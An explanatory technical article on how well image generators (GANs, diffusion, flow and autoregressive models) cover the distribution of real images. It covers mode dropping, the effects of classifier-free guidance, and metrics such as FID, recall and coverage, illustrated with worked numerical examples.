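# How well image generators cover the distribution of real images

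## What it means for a generator to cover real images

An image generator is a program that makes new pictures after training on a large collection of existing ones. *Introducing Images 2.6* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that people make 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's tools alone.

Fidelity is how closely a single generated picture resembles a real one. Coverage is how well a generator's whole output includes the kinds of picture that occur in reality, about as often as they occur. A generator can have high fidelity and poor coverage. Li and Malik (2018), in *On the Implicit Assumptions of GANs* (GANs are an early family of generators), described the extreme case, in which a small model uses all its capacity on a few kinds of picture and makes those few look excellent. Someone browsing the results would have trouble noticing that other kinds were missing, because nobody can remember a million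 training images for comparison.

### Distributions, support and modes

Suppose someone draws a photograph at random from all the photographs of dogs in the world. A Labrador on a lawn, facing the camera, would come up often. A Bedlington terrier asleep on a boat, seen from behind, would hardly ever come up. The distribution of dog photographs assigns to every possible image its chance of being drawn.

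Its support is the set of images that have more than a negligible chance of appearing. Many distributions, such as the bell curve, give every point some density, so without a threshold nothing would lie outside the support. *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation* (Aithal, Maini and colleagues, 2024) therefore sets a very small threshold ε and counts an image x as inside the support when its density q(x) is at least ε. By this definition, the support includes the terrier on the boat but not a dog with a head at each end.

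Modes are clusters of similar images within a distribution, and whoever counts them chooses how finely to divide them. ImageNet, the labelled photo collection researchers use most for this work, has 120 classes of dog breed, according to *Large image datasets* (2020). Counting each breed as one mode gives 120 modes, but splitting each breed by ten settings and five viewpoints gives 6,000. A generator that showed every breed, but always on a lawn and from the front, would cover all 120 modes in the first count and 2% of the 6,000 in the second.

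### How generators produce images

A generator also has a distribution, which is how often it produces each kind of picture when given random numbers. We compare this distribution with the real one. There are several ways to turn the random numbers into a picture.

Generative adversarial networks, or GANs, date from 2014. One network turns a list of random numbers into a picture in a single pass. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell these pictures from real ones, and its outputs are used to train the first. After training, the discriminator plays no part in making new images (Chen, 2026, *How Generative Models Generate*). GANs have fallen behind at following written prompts, but *Visual Generation in the New Era* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) still recommends them where speed matters most.

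Diffusion models generate images by removing noise. Training adds known amounts of random noise to real images, and the network learns to predict that noise from the noisy image. Generation starts from pure noise and uses the network's predictions to make the image slightly cleaner over many steps. Flow-matching models also turn noise into images, but their networks learn to predict a velocity. Training pairs a noise sample z with a real image y and draws the straight line x_t = (1 − t)z + ty between them. The training target is the velocity along that line, y − z. Many lines can pass through the same point, so the network learns the average of their velocities there. To generate an image, the program starts from random noise and follows the learned velocities.

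Autoregressive models represent an image as a sequence of small units called tokens and generate them one at a time, drawing each from probabilities that depend on the tokens so far. Most text generators work the same way. Hybrids are also common. Wu and colleagues describe the usual arrangement, in which an autoregressive part plans the content and a diffusion or flow part renders the pixels. Outsiders often cannot tell which type of model a commercial product uses. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI's new image model reasons before it draws* (2026), OpenAI would not say whether its Images 2.0 model was diffusion, autoregressive or hybrid.

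Any of these families can take instructions. A class-conditional generator accepts a label from a fixed list, usually the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, and the natural comparison is between its images for a label, such as "Bedlington terrier", and real photographs with that label. A text-to-image model accepts a written prompt, which makes coverage harder to define. The prompt "a dog" leaves breed, setting and viewpoint open, and a model that almost never produces a terrier on a boat for that prompt may still produce one well when the prompt specifies it. A text-to-image model therefore has a different distribution for every prompt, and a claim about what it leaves out needs to specify the prompts used.

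Classifier-free guidance makes a diffusion model follow its label or prompt more closely. At each step, the model makes one prediction with the prompt and one without it, then exaggerates the difference between them. This usually makes the images less varied. Distillation speeds up generation. The original diffusion models needed hundreds of steps or more per image, and distillation trains a fast student model to imitate a slow teacher in a few steps, or even one. The student has its own distribution, which may differ from the teacher's.

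### Four ways to miss

A generator may never produce a Bedlington terrier, which is the purest form of mode dropping. If no realistic amount of sampling would produce one, the terriers lie in a support gap.

A generator may also produce some kinds of image too rarely. For example, it might make a terrier once in 5,000 dog pictures when the real rate is once in 1,000. *Revisiting Precision and Recall Definition for Generative Model Evaluation* (2019) distinguishes this "mode reweighting" from mode dropping. Terriers are still in the generator's support, so it would pass a test that checked only whether it can make one. In practice, rare and absent modes can be hard to tell apart, because an image that appears once in ten billion samples will almost certainly not appear in a million. Li and Malik define mode dropping as giving a mode low density, not necessarily zero.

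Crowding inside a mode is harder to spot. A generator may produce terriers at the right rate but show nearly all of them in profile on the same sort of grass. *Black-Box Diagnosis and Calibration on GAN Intra-Mode Collapse* (2021) gives the example of a generator that produces every handwritten digit, but each in only a few writing styles. Sorting the output with a classifier and counting the classes cannot detect this. In GANs, crowding can take the form of many different random inputs producing nearly the same picture, which *Pairing Regularization for Mitigating Many-to-One Collapse in GANs* (2026) tries to correct. Whether crowding is distinct from dropping depends on how finely one defines the modes. The terriers in profile are a case of crowding if each breed is a mode, but a case of dropping if each combination of breed, setting and viewpoint is a mode.

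The remaining failure is generating images that fall between modes and should not exist. Aithal and colleagues trained a diffusion model on small black-and-white pictures with three columns, where a triangle could appear in the left column, a square in the middle and a pentagon in the right, each with probability one half. No training picture contained the same shape twice, but a small fraction of the generated ones did. A model they trained on 5,000 photographs of hands likewise produced hands with extra or missing fingers. They call the mechanism mode interpolation, and also studied it in a much simpler setting, by training a model on single numbers drawn from three narrow bell curves centred on 1, 2 and 3. Some of the 100 million numbers the model generated fell in the empty stretches between the curves. Such numbers were rarer when the model had more training data or the curves were further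 apart.

The cause is still in dispute. Aithal and colleagues attribute it to the network smoothing a function that should change sharply between modes. Ashiq, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Why DDIM Hallucinates More Than DDPM*, proved for well-separated clusters that the problem can arise even when that function is exact. Without fresh noise during sampling, a sample can get stuck near the midpoint between two clusters, and adding noise gives it a chance to escape. Sobieski, Tivnan and colleagues (2026), in *Local Intrinsic Dimension Unveils Hallucinations in Diffusion Models*, say that interpolation is a partial explanation and that the root causes of malformed images remain an open question. This is strictly a failure of fidelity, but the same generator can also miss modes.

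Papers use the terms "mode dropping" and "mode collapse" inconsistently. *Empirical Analysis of Overfitting and Mode Drop in GAN Training* (2020) treats "mode drop (or collapse)" as one thing. *Diverse Image Synthesis from Semantic Layouts via Conditional IMLE* (2018) uses "mode collapse" for a generator ignoring some of the real images, which others would call dropping. *CADMA* (2026), which proposes a new coverage measure, uses "mode dropping" for regions where the generator produces some samples but too few, and excludes modes that have vanished entirely from its dropping score. It acknowledges in a footnote that usage varies. The most useful convention is to use "mode dropping" for a mode that a generator almost never produces and "mode collapse" for samples that crowd into a few modes. "Model collapse" is a different term, for the decline that can follow when people train new generators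 on the output of old ones.

### Real according to which collection?

Researchers cannot draw at random from all the dog photographs in the world, so they compare the generator's output with a chosen collection of real images, called the reference set. It may be ImageNet, images gathered from the web, or a hospital's archive of scans. Each leaves out some kinds of images and has too many of others.

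ImageNet's flaws are the best documented. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024), in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*, note that dog breeds take up more than a tenth of it. Of the 50 "planetarium" images in its validation set, which researchers hold back for testing, 34 show the same building in Buenos Aires. The "canoe" class contains mainly canoes in the training set but only kayaks in the validation set. A generator that had learned the training images perfectly would therefore seem to get canoes wrong if judged against the validation images.

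Geography is a larger problem. Shankar, Halpern and colleagues (2017), in *No Classification without Representation*, traced the country of origin for part of the full 14-million-image ImageNet collection. About 45% of those images came from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India. They also asked people in Hyderabad to find pictures of bridegrooms from their own communities, and a classifier trained on ImageNet tended to label these as chain mail. *Bugs in the Data* (2022) found that images in ImageNet's animal classes were also strongly biased towards the United States and Europe. A generator could reproduce ImageNet's geographic bias exactly, earn a perfect coverage score against ImageNet, and still hardly ever show an Indian wedding.

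The same goes for narrower collections. *M3-Score* (2026) measures the coverage of radiology generators as the share of real scans that have a generated scan close by. A full score against one hospital's archive would mean that the generator covers the sorts of patients scanned there, but would not show how well it covers other patients. The big text-to-image models are harder to test because outsiders cannot inspect their training images. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* mentions public internet data, data from partners, and data from users and human trainers, but gives no proportions. Outside testers have to supply their own reference set, and if they find a gap, they usually cannot tell whether it came from the training data or the model.

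### A generator and a dataset drawn from it

Purely by chance, a sample of 10,000 images can lack a kind of picture that is in the generator's distribution. Suppose one in 10,000 real images shows a terrier on a boat, and a generator produces such images at exactly that rate. The probability that 10,000 independent draws contain none is (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or about 37%. If the generator produces them at half the real rate, the probability rises to about 61%.

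| Images drawn | Chance that the type is absent, at the true rate (1 in 10,000) | Chance that it is absent, at half the rate (1 in 20,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 37% | 61% |
| 30,000 | 5% | 22% |
| 100,000 | 0.005% | 0.7% |

One missing type in a folder of this size is therefore weak evidence against the generator. A flawless generator would miss the type 37% of the time, so the type's absence is only 2.7 times as likely with a generator that can never produce it. A random set of 10,000 real photographs would also lack the type 37% of the time, which is a reason to be careful about small reference sets.

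A single missing type doesn't prove that a generator is flawed, but the number missing across many rare types can help distinguish a flawed generator from a flawless one. Suppose 1,000 types each have a true rate of one in 10,000, so that together they make up a tenth of all images. A folder of 10,000 images from the flawless generator will lack about 368 of these types on average, and a folder from the generator that halves their rates will lack about 607. Larger samples also help. *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026) compared real and generated images under the same labels and captions, and found that the variety of the real images grew faster as the samples got bigger, making the gap clearer.

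Coverage matters in practice because people train classifiers and other models on generated images, and a classifier can't learn from a kind of image that its training set lacks. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026) hypothesizes that newer text-to-image models have sacrificed a realistic spread of images for realism in single images, and that this partly explains why they are disappointing sources of training data.

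## What theory predicts about missing modes

Some training objectives penalise a generator heavily for leaving out a kind of image, and others hardly at all. The penalty depends on how the objective measures the gap between the real distribution, p, and the generator's distribution, q.

### Forward and reverse KL divergence

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the standard measure of how much the distribution of generated images, q, differs from the distribution of real images, p. It has two directions. Forward KL is the average of log(p(x)/q(x)) over real images x, and reverse KL is the average of log(q(x)/p(x)) over generated images. Both are zero when the distributions match and positive otherwise.

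Suppose half of all real dog photographs show Labradors and half show terriers, and a generator makes perfect Labradors but no terriers. It gives each Labrador image twice its real probability, so log(q/p) is log 2 for every generated image, and reverse KL is log 2, or about 0.69. Reverse KL averages only over generated images, so the missing terriers don't enter the average. Forward KL averages over real photographs, and q is zero for half of them, so forward KL is infinite.

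The penalties swap when a generator produces unrealistic images instead of missing real ones. If 95% of its output matches reality exactly and the other 5% shows impossible dogs, forward KL is only −log 0.95, or about 0.05, while reverse KL is infinite. Padala and Gujar (2018), in *Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)*, conclude that forward KL favours covering every mode, even if some images are unrealistic, and that reverse KL favours good images, even if some modes are missing.

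The penalty is infinite only when a mode is completely absent. A generator that makes terriers 1% of the time instead of 50% has a forward KL of about 1.6. Producing a one-in-10,000 type at half its real rate adds only about 0.00002. Forward KL therefore strongly discourages a generator from dropping rare types entirely, but does little to stop it from underrepresenting them.

GAN objectives are closer to reverse KL. With a perfect discriminator, the original GAN objective minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares p and q with an equal blend of the two. The all-Labrador generator scores about 0.22 out of a maximum of 0.69. Early in training, the discriminator rejects nearly everything the generator produces, which leaves the generator almost no signal to learn from, so developers usually use a variant called the −log D objective. Li and Malik cite a proof by Arjovsky and Bottou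 that this variant minimises reverse KL minus a bounded quantity, which would explain why GANs drop modes.

But the proof assumes an unlimited discriminator and access to the true distribution, and Li and Malik point out that neither exists in practice. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between a finite set of training images and any generator with a continuous density is log 2, whatever images the generator produces. Reverse KL is infinite or undefined for any generator that produces images outside the training set. Real GANs can't be minimising either quantity, so reverse KL is at best a guide to their tendencies.

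### What a limited discriminator cannot detect

In *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017) dropped the assumption that the discriminator is unlimited. A discriminator gives each image a score between 0 and 1, and they defined the "neural net distance" between two distributions as the largest difference in average score that any discriminator of a given size can produce. A GAN's generator succeeds when this distance is close to zero.

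A generator can fool a discriminator without producing much variety. Suppose a generator outputs only m images, drawn at random from the real distribution, each equally often. Any one discriminator's average score over the m images will be close to its average over all real images, for the same reason that an opinion poll works. A network with p parameters can represent only a limited number of meaningfully different discriminators. Once m reaches roughly p/ε², times a constant and a logarithmic factor, the averages agree to within ε for all of them at once. No discriminator of that size can then tell the m images from the full distribution. Giving it more real images doesn't help, because it is limited by its size.

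With ten million parameters and ε = 0.1, though, p/ε² is a billion images, far more than ImageNet contains. The proof shows that GAN training cannot enforce full diversity, but not that a discriminator would miss a generator stuck on a few hundred pictures. Arora and colleagues report that a follow-up experiment, the birthday test, confirmed the lack of diversity in trained GANs. They also suggest that if human vision works like a network of moderate size, images could look realistic to people even when the GAN has not learned the distribution.

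Later work found conditions that avoid this problem. *Approximability of Discriminators Implies Diversity in GANs* (2018) proves that discriminators designed for a particular family of generators can approximate the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance one must move probability to turn one distribution into the other. A small score then rules out significant mode dropping. *Distribution Approximation and Statistical Estimation Guarantees of Generative Adversarial Networks* (2020) notes that such guarantees hold in examples where some generator in the family can reproduce the data distribution exactly, which is a strong assumption for photographs.

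### Why diffusion models should do better

Autoregressive models maximise likelihood, which amounts to minimising forward KL divergence from the training set. The likelihood is a product over the training images, so a density near zero for any one image greatly lowers it. Li and Malik conclude that such training effectively disallows mode dropping. This applies only to kinds of image in the training set.

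Diffusion training uses a different loss with a similar tendency. The network learns the score, which is the gradient of the log density of noisy images and points towards more probable images. Predicting the noise is equivalent, because the score is minus the predicted noise divided by the noise level. The loss is the squared error of the learned score, averaged over noisy versions of real images. Every training image contributes to this loss, and there is no discriminator that the model could fool with a few good images.

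Chen, Chewi and colleagues (2022) proved in *Sampling is as easy as learning the score* that a model with a good score can sample correctly, even from distributions with many separate modes. They assume that the true score changes smoothly at every noise level and that the data have finite variance and a finite KL divergence from a bell curve. If the root-mean-square error of the learned score is at most about ε, the output comes within ε of the real distribution in total variation, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of images. The number of sampling steps needed grows in proportion to the number of dimensions and to 1/ε². For data confined to a thin surface, as natural images may be, they give a similar guarantee in Wasserstein distance.

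*An Overview of Diffusion Models* (2024) describes several sampling theories in which the output is close to the data as long as the score is accurate. Chen and colleagues say that it is not currently possible to prove that a network learns an accurate score. They also show that for some mixtures of bell curves, known hardness results imply that no efficient method can learn the score.

A generator can satisfy this guarantee and still miss rare kinds of image. Each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes holds about 0.1% of the images, so an unconditional generator could omit ten classes and still be within 0.01 of the real distribution in total variation. The training loss also gives rare types little weight because it averages over all images. If a type makes up one in 10,000 images, the network's squared error on it can be a hundred times larger than elsewhere while raising the total loss by only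 1%. Chen and colleagues expect learned scores to be inaccurate where the density is very low, since training includes few or no samples from those regions.

How often a diffusion model produces each mode depends mostly on the early, noisy sampling steps. Near a well-separated cluster, the data density is the cluster's share of the data multiplied by the cluster's own density. The score is the gradient of the log density, and the logarithm turns the share into an added constant with zero gradient. At low noise, the score therefore contains almost no information about how common the cluster is. The shares matter at high noise, where the clusters overlap and the score points towards a weighted average of them. A small error in the score at high noise can change how many images of terriers, for example, the model generates, even if each image looks right.

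### Images between modes

A learned score is also unreliable in the gaps between modes, because no training images lie there. Aithal and colleagues tested their smoothing explanation in the experiment with narrow bell curves, where the true score is known. When they replaced the network's smoothed score with the true one and changed nothing else, no samples landed in the gaps.

They also trained a model on 25 clusters arranged in a square grid. Stray samples appeared only between nearest-neighbour clusters, and rotating the grid rotated this pattern. In the one-dimensional experiment, using more sampling steps produced fewer stray samples. With the pictures of triangles, squares and pentagons, the blending seems to happen inside the network. Images with two squares fell between two groups of valid images in the network's internal representation, but they were not pixel averages of those images.

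About 5% of those generated pictures contained a repeated shape. As with the impossible dogs, this would add only about 0.05 to forward KL, which helps explain why a model that covers its modes well can still make malformed images. Aithal and colleagues found that the model's prediction of the final image fluctuates more during sampling when the result will be malformed. Filtering out images with high fluctuation removed 95% of the malformed shape pictures and kept 95% of the good ones. On about 130 generated images of hands, which they labelled manually, the filter removed 80% of the malformed images and kept 81% of the good ones. Filtering can remove images that fall between modes, but it can't add a mode that the generator misses.

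### Guidance and the tilted density

Everything so far concerns how well a generator learns a distribution. Classifier-free guidance then changes the distribution on purpose. Almost all text-to-image diffusion models use it, because without it their images tend to be incoherent and to match the prompt poorly. Bradley and Nakkiran (2024), in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector*, write the guided score at noise level t, for an image x and a label or prompt c, as

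γ ∇log p_t(x|c) + (1 − γ) ∇log p_t(x)

where γ is the guidance strength. At γ = 1 this is the ordinary conditional score. At γ = 3 it is three times the conditional score minus twice the unconditional one.

Without noise, the guided score is exactly the score of the tilted density, which is proportional to p(x|c)^γ p(x)^(1−γ). Suppose a class has two subtypes, at 90% and 10%, that are equally probable under the unconditional distribution. The factor p(x)^(1−γ) is the same for both and cancels. At γ = 3 the subtypes have weights 0.9³ = 0.729 and 0.1³ = 0.001, so the rare one falls from 10% to about 0.14%.

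This result depends heavily on the equal unconditional probabilities. By Bayes' rule, the tilted density is proportional to p(x|c) p(c|x)^(γ−1), so tilting favours images that strongly suggest the label. If pictures of dogs on lawns and dogs on boats are equally common overall, but most of the boat pictures have captions about the boat, tilting nearly eliminates the boat pictures for the prompt "a dog". If instead both subtypes always carry the same label and no other images do, p(c|x) is 1 for both, and the rare subtype stays at 10% however large γ is. In theory, tilting removes images that are weak evidence for the prompt, and these are often but not always the rare ones.

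Real samplers do not draw from the tilted density, because guidance combines the two scores at every noise level, and combining two noisy distributions gives a different result from combining the clean ones and then adding noise. Bradley and Nakkiran solved one case exactly, in which the conditional and unconditional distributions are bell curves centred on zero with variances of 1 and 2. At γ = 3, the tilted density has variance 0.5. A sampler that adds fresh noise at each step (DDPM) produces a variance of about 0.39, and a deterministic one (DDIM) produces 0.25. Without guidance, both samplers would give the correct variance of 1.

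In another example, both samplers shifted the chosen class's images even though the two classes form well-separated clusters, so tilting should change almost nothing. The shift occurs because the clusters overlap at high noise, and guidance acts there too. Bradley and Nakkiran proved that guided DDPM is equivalent, in the limit of very small steps, to alternating an ordinary denoising step with a random step aimed at a tilted density of strength 2γ − 1, which is 5 when γ = 3. They built this alternating sampler for Stable Diffusion XL and found its images qualitatively similar to those from ordinary guidance.

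### How guidance loses modes during sampling

Those exact results assume that each class is a single bell curve, which has no rare mode to lose. Jin, Shi and Gu analysed classes with several modes in *Stage-wise Dynamics of Classifier-Free Guidance in Diffusion Models* (September 2025). They assume that the conditional distribution is a mixture of equally wide bell curves and the unconditional distribution is a single broader one centred on zero. They also assume a deterministic sampler with exact scores. Their results on weak and strong modes are for two modes at equal distances from the centre. These modes have equal unconditional density, as in the 90/10 example.

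In their account, sampling goes through three stages:

- **Direction shift.** While noise is high, the conditional score shows only the average of the class's modes, weighted by how common they are. Guidance pulls samples towards γ times that average. If the common mode lies at 1 and the rare one at −1, with shares of 90% and 10%, the average is 0.8, and at γ = 3 the pull is towards 2.4.
- **Mode separation.** As the noise falls, each sample heads for one mode. A region that leads to the rare mode still exists, and it does not shrink as guidance gets stronger. But few samples reach it, because the early pull has moved most of them to the other side.
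- **Concentration.** Once samples have settled into a mode, guidance draws them closer together, so details such as pose and texture vary less.

Jin and colleagues checked this on Stable Diffusion 3.5, largely by comparing images. For the prompt "A view of a bathroom that is clean", using strong guidance only in the early steps produced rooms about as uniform as using it throughout, while weak early guidance produced more varied rooms. To test the last stage, they added small disturbances partway through sampling and then raised the guidance. The images differed less than under constant moderate guidance, with a mean squared difference of 0.0025 compared with 0.0103. This is weak evidence because the comparison covers one prompt and the two runs also differed in the middle steps.

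In a broader test, they generated 16 images for each of 1,000 captions, using ten sampling steps, and scored how different the images for each caption were. The score was 1.066 at a guidance strength of 3, 1.105 at 7 and 1.081 at 9, rather than falling steadily as the theory would suggest. Strong guidance also made colours much more saturated, which may have increased the measured differences. At strength 9, a schedule that applied weak guidance early, strong guidance in the middle and weak guidance late raised the score to 1.223, in line with their account.

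Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues derive the guided distribution itself in *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* (November 2026). They also model the class as a mixture of bell curves and the unconditional distribution as a single bell curve. They assume that every mode is the same distance from the centre, that all the bell curves, including the unconditional one, have the same covariance, and that sampling is deterministic and uses exact scores. Under these assumptions, the guided density is a product of two factors.

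One factor is a magnified copy of the class. It multiplies each mode's offset from the unconditional centre by γ, and its covariance by γ too, which corresponds to exaggerated class features. The other factor is a weight proportional to

exp(−(γ − 1)‖z‖² / 2γ)

where z is the starting noise that the sampler turns into the image, measured relative to the modes' own spread. The weight is largest at z = 0, so guided images concentrate around the "zero-noise sample", the picture that the sampler would make from a completely blank start.

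This concentration is bounded. The fraction (γ − 1)/2γ never exceeds one half, and Pfrommer and colleagues proved that the weight behaves like a bell curve around the zero-noise sample that is never narrower than one of the original modes. So strong guidance does not shrink the output to a single image. The bound concerns the spread around that sample, however, and does not protect a rare mode far away from it. This becomes clear when the 90/10 case goes into the one-dimensional version of their model, with the two modes well separated:

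| Guidance strength γ | Rare subtype's share in the tilted density | Rare subtype's share under deterministic guided sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1.2% | 3.5% |
| 3 | 0.14% | 1.3% |
| 5 | 0.002% | 0.2% |

Without guidance, starting noise more than 1.28 standard deviations to the rare side produces the rare subtype. With guidance at γ = 3, the threshold rises to 2.22, and noise between the two thresholds produces the common subtype instead. The rare subtype loses nearly nine tenths of its images, though its share is still about ten times what the tilted density gives it. In Bradley and Nakkiran's bell-curve case, the samplers were narrower than the tilted density, so the tilted density can either overstate or understate how much variety guidance removes.

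Pfrommer and colleagues tested their predictions on Stable Diffusion 1.5, FLUX.2-klein-base-9B and class-conditional models that they trained on ImageNet. For each of four classes and four prompts, they generated 10,000 images at each guidance strength. Stronger guidance moved clusters of images along the predicted directions and had no net effect along random ones. The zero-noise sample was harder to test because starting from zero noise often produces badly distorted images, so they started from noise with its coarse structure removed instead.

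They then looked at prompts with two plausible outcomes, such as an animal facing left or right. In the five examples they highlight, stronger guidance increased the share of images matching the zero-noise sample, but some images still showed the other outcome even at γ = 12. These five prompts had the largest increases among the 29 that passed an initial screening, so they show that the effect occurs but not how common it is.

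Pfrommer and colleagues call the shared covariance unrealistic because unconditional images should vary more than images of one class. They also review theories that reach other conclusions. Chidambaram and colleagues proved that for certain mixtures, stronger guidance pushes samples to the edge of a class and away from its modes. Pavasovic and colleagues found that for two clusters, the distortions from guidance vanish as the number of dimensions grows, which would make them unimportant for images.

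Much of the disagreement is about how well the model has learned the unconditional distribution. If it has learned the distribution in full detail, guidance does not suppress a rare subtype that belongs only to its own class. If it has learned only a blurry average, it assigns common and rare subtypes about the same probability without a prompt, and guidance suppresses the rare ones. Pfrommer and colleagues favour the second explanation because unconditional samples look much worse than conditional ones, and because their ImageNet samples generated without labels fell into less distinct classes. They add that better unconditional models might reduce the benefits of guidance. Developers routinely distil guided models into faster ones, which inherit any skew that guidance introduced.

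## How coverage is measured, and where the measures fail

Most measures of coverage first use a pretrained network, called a feature extractor, to turn each real and generated image into a vector, ideally giving similar images nearby vectors. A formula then compares the two sets of vectors. Comparing pixels directly works badly because shifting a photograph by one pixel changes many pixel values but leaves the picture looking the same.

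### FID

The Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, dates from 2017 and is still the standard score for image generators. It uses 2,048 features from Inception, a network trained to classify ImageNet photographs. If the real vectors have mean μ_r and covariance Σ_r, and the generated ones have μ_g and Σ_g, then

FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^½)

where Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. Lower is better. With a single feature, the formula reduces to the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations.

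FID compares only the means and covariances of the features of real and generated images. Suppose the real data are an equal mixture of two bell curves, N(−3, 1) and N(3, 1), where N(m, v) has mean m and variance v. The mixture has mean 0 and variance 1 + 3² = 10, so a generator that produces the single bell curve N(0, 10) gets a perfect score of zero. Yet about 25% of its samples fall between −1 and 1, where only 2% of the real data lie.

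FID can miss dropped modes in the same way. Suppose the real data form six equally common clusters, centred on −7, −5, −1, 1, 5 and 7, each with variance 1. Their overall mean is 0 and their variance is 26. A generator that produces only the clusters at −5 and 5, equally often, has the same mean and variance, so its FID is zero even though it has dropped four of the six modes. An exact match is unlikely across 2,048 features, and FID usually rises when a generator loses a large mode. But unrealistic images can also raise FID, so a rise doesn't show that modes are missing. Some developers have also used FID as a training loss, which makes a low score harder to interpret.

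### Precision, recall, density and coverage

Researchers separate fidelity from coverage with pairs of scores based on nearest neighbours. To compute the most common recall score, they draw a ball around every generated vector, with a radius equal to the distance to the kth nearest other generated vector. The balls are therefore small where generated images are dense and large where they are sparse, and together they estimate the generator's support. Recall is the share of real vectors that lie inside at least one ball. Precision is the share of generated vectors that lie inside at least one ball drawn the same way around the real vectors.

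*Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* (Naeem, Oh and colleagues, 2020) proposed replacing these measures with density and coverage, which use balls drawn around real vectors only. Coverage is the share of these balls that contain at least one generated vector. Density is the average number of balls that a generated vector falls in, divided by k, and it can exceed 1.

A one-dimensional example with k = 1 shows how the scores differ. The real points are 0, 1, 2, 10, 11 and 12, which form two clusters. The generated points are 0.2, 0.9 and 1.8, so the generator has dropped the right-hand cluster.

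For recall, the ball around each generated point extends to its nearest generated neighbour. The balls around 0.2, 0.9 and 1.8 therefore run from −0.5 to 0.9, from 0.2 to 1.6, and from 0.9 to 2.7. They contain the real points 0, 1 and 2, so recall is 3/6, or 0.50. For coverage, the balls are around the real points, and each has radius 1 because the nearest real neighbour is always at distance 1. The three balls on the left contain generated points and the three on the right do not, so coverage is also 0.50.

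Now the generator adds one bad sample at 6, in the empty space between the clusters. Its nearest generated neighbour is at 1.8, so its ball has radius 4.2 and stretches from 1.8 to 10.2. This ball contains the real point at 10, so recall rises to 0.67, even though the generator has produced nothing resembling the right-hand cluster. Coverage stays at 0.50 because the new sample is outside every real ball.

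| Generated points | Precision | Recall | Density | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.9, 1.8 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.2, 0.9, 1.8, 6 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.2, 6 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.33 |

In the last row, removing two good samples raises recall again, because the two remaining points are so far apart that their balls cover nearly everything.

Suppose the generator is perfect and the real and generated samples are large and equal in size. The k images nearest to any real image are then each equally likely to be real or generated, and the real image counts as uncovered only if all k are real. Expected coverage is therefore 1 − 1/2^k. This is only 0.50 at k = 1, so k is larger in practice. Naeem and colleagues recommend k = 5 with 10,000 images in each sample, which gives an expected coverage of 0.969. The formula holds for any type of data and any number of features,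 whereas recall has no such formula.

The Vendi score measures the variety of generated images without a reference set. The calculation starts with an n × n table of similarities between the n images, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical, and divides it by n. The eigenvalues λ_i of the divided table add up to 1, and the score is exp(−Σ λ_i log λ_i), which acts as an effective number of different images. Ten identical images score 1 and ten unrelated ones score 10. If five are copies of one image and five are copies of another, unrelated image, the score is 2, while a nine-to-one split gives 1.38. Because the calculation doesn't use real images, varied but unrealistic images can score high, and a low score may be correct for a narrow subject.

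### Tests with known answers

Nobody knows the true coverage of a large image generator, so researchers test the measures on artificial data, where they can work out what value a good measure should give. Naeem and colleagues started with the easiest case, drawing both the "real" and "generated" samples from the same 64-dimensional normal distribution. Coverage was 0.97, close to its theoretical value, but recall was only 0.67, because the balls it uses around the generated samples leave gaps that new samples from the same distribution often fall into.

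They also tested how outliers affect the scores of real generators. They took images from StyleGAN models trained on faces and on bedrooms, and set aside the most isolated images, about one for every ten others. These had more distortions and stranger content. Putting them back raised recall by more than 11% for faces and 15% for bedrooms, relative to its value without them, while coverage rose by less than 2%. So a real generator can raise its recall by making worse images, as with the bad sample at 6.

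One test of mode dropping used ten clusters and removed nine of them in two ways. Deleting the clusters one after another made recall and coverage both fall steadily. When all nine were thinned together and their samples moved into the tenth, coverage fell gradually, but recall did not fall until the tenth cluster held 90% of the samples. The result was the same for handwritten digits when zeros gradually replaced the other nine digits. Recall estimates only the support of a distribution, so it can miss severe underrepresentation.

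Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, turned such tests into a benchmark and applied it to six pairs of scores. Besides recall and coverage, the diversity scores were:

- integrated β-recall, which fits a single sphere around the generated data after a specially trained network has rearranged them;
- recall cover, which requires several generated points near a real one;
- symmetric recall, the smaller of recall and coverage;
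- probabilistic recall, which replaces the in-or-out decision with an estimated probability.

The main mode-dropping checks again used ten clusters, in 1, 8 and 64 dimensions, with 1,000 real and 1,000 generated points. To pass, a diversity score had to fall by at least 0.2 overall, with part of the fall coming before the end. With thinning, the score had to be at least 0.1 below its starting value 95% of the way through, a lenient requirement. In another check, the real data had five clusters, and the generator produced one of them at first, then all five, then up to five invented clusters as well. Diversity scores had to rise and then stay high.

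| Check | Recall | Coverage | β-recall | Recall cover | Symmetric recall | Probabilistic recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters deleted one by one | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| Nine clusters thinned together | fail | pass | fail | pass | fail | pass |
| Clusters missing, then invented | pass | fail | fail | fail | fail | pass |
| Passes on all 30 criteria | 9 | 13 | 9 | 13 | 9 | 10 |

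The 30 criteria also cover outliers, sample size, rescaling and whether scores come within 0.05 of 0 or 1 when they should. Fidelity scores did somewhat better, with density passing 18 criteria and precision 11. Every score failed to detect a large difference in one dimension when many other dimensions were identical, because ordinary distance combines all the dimensions and the irrelevant ones hide the difference. All six diversity scores also behaved inconsistently when one wide bell curve replaced two separate clusters, much as in the FID example, while the six fidelity scores got worse, as they should.

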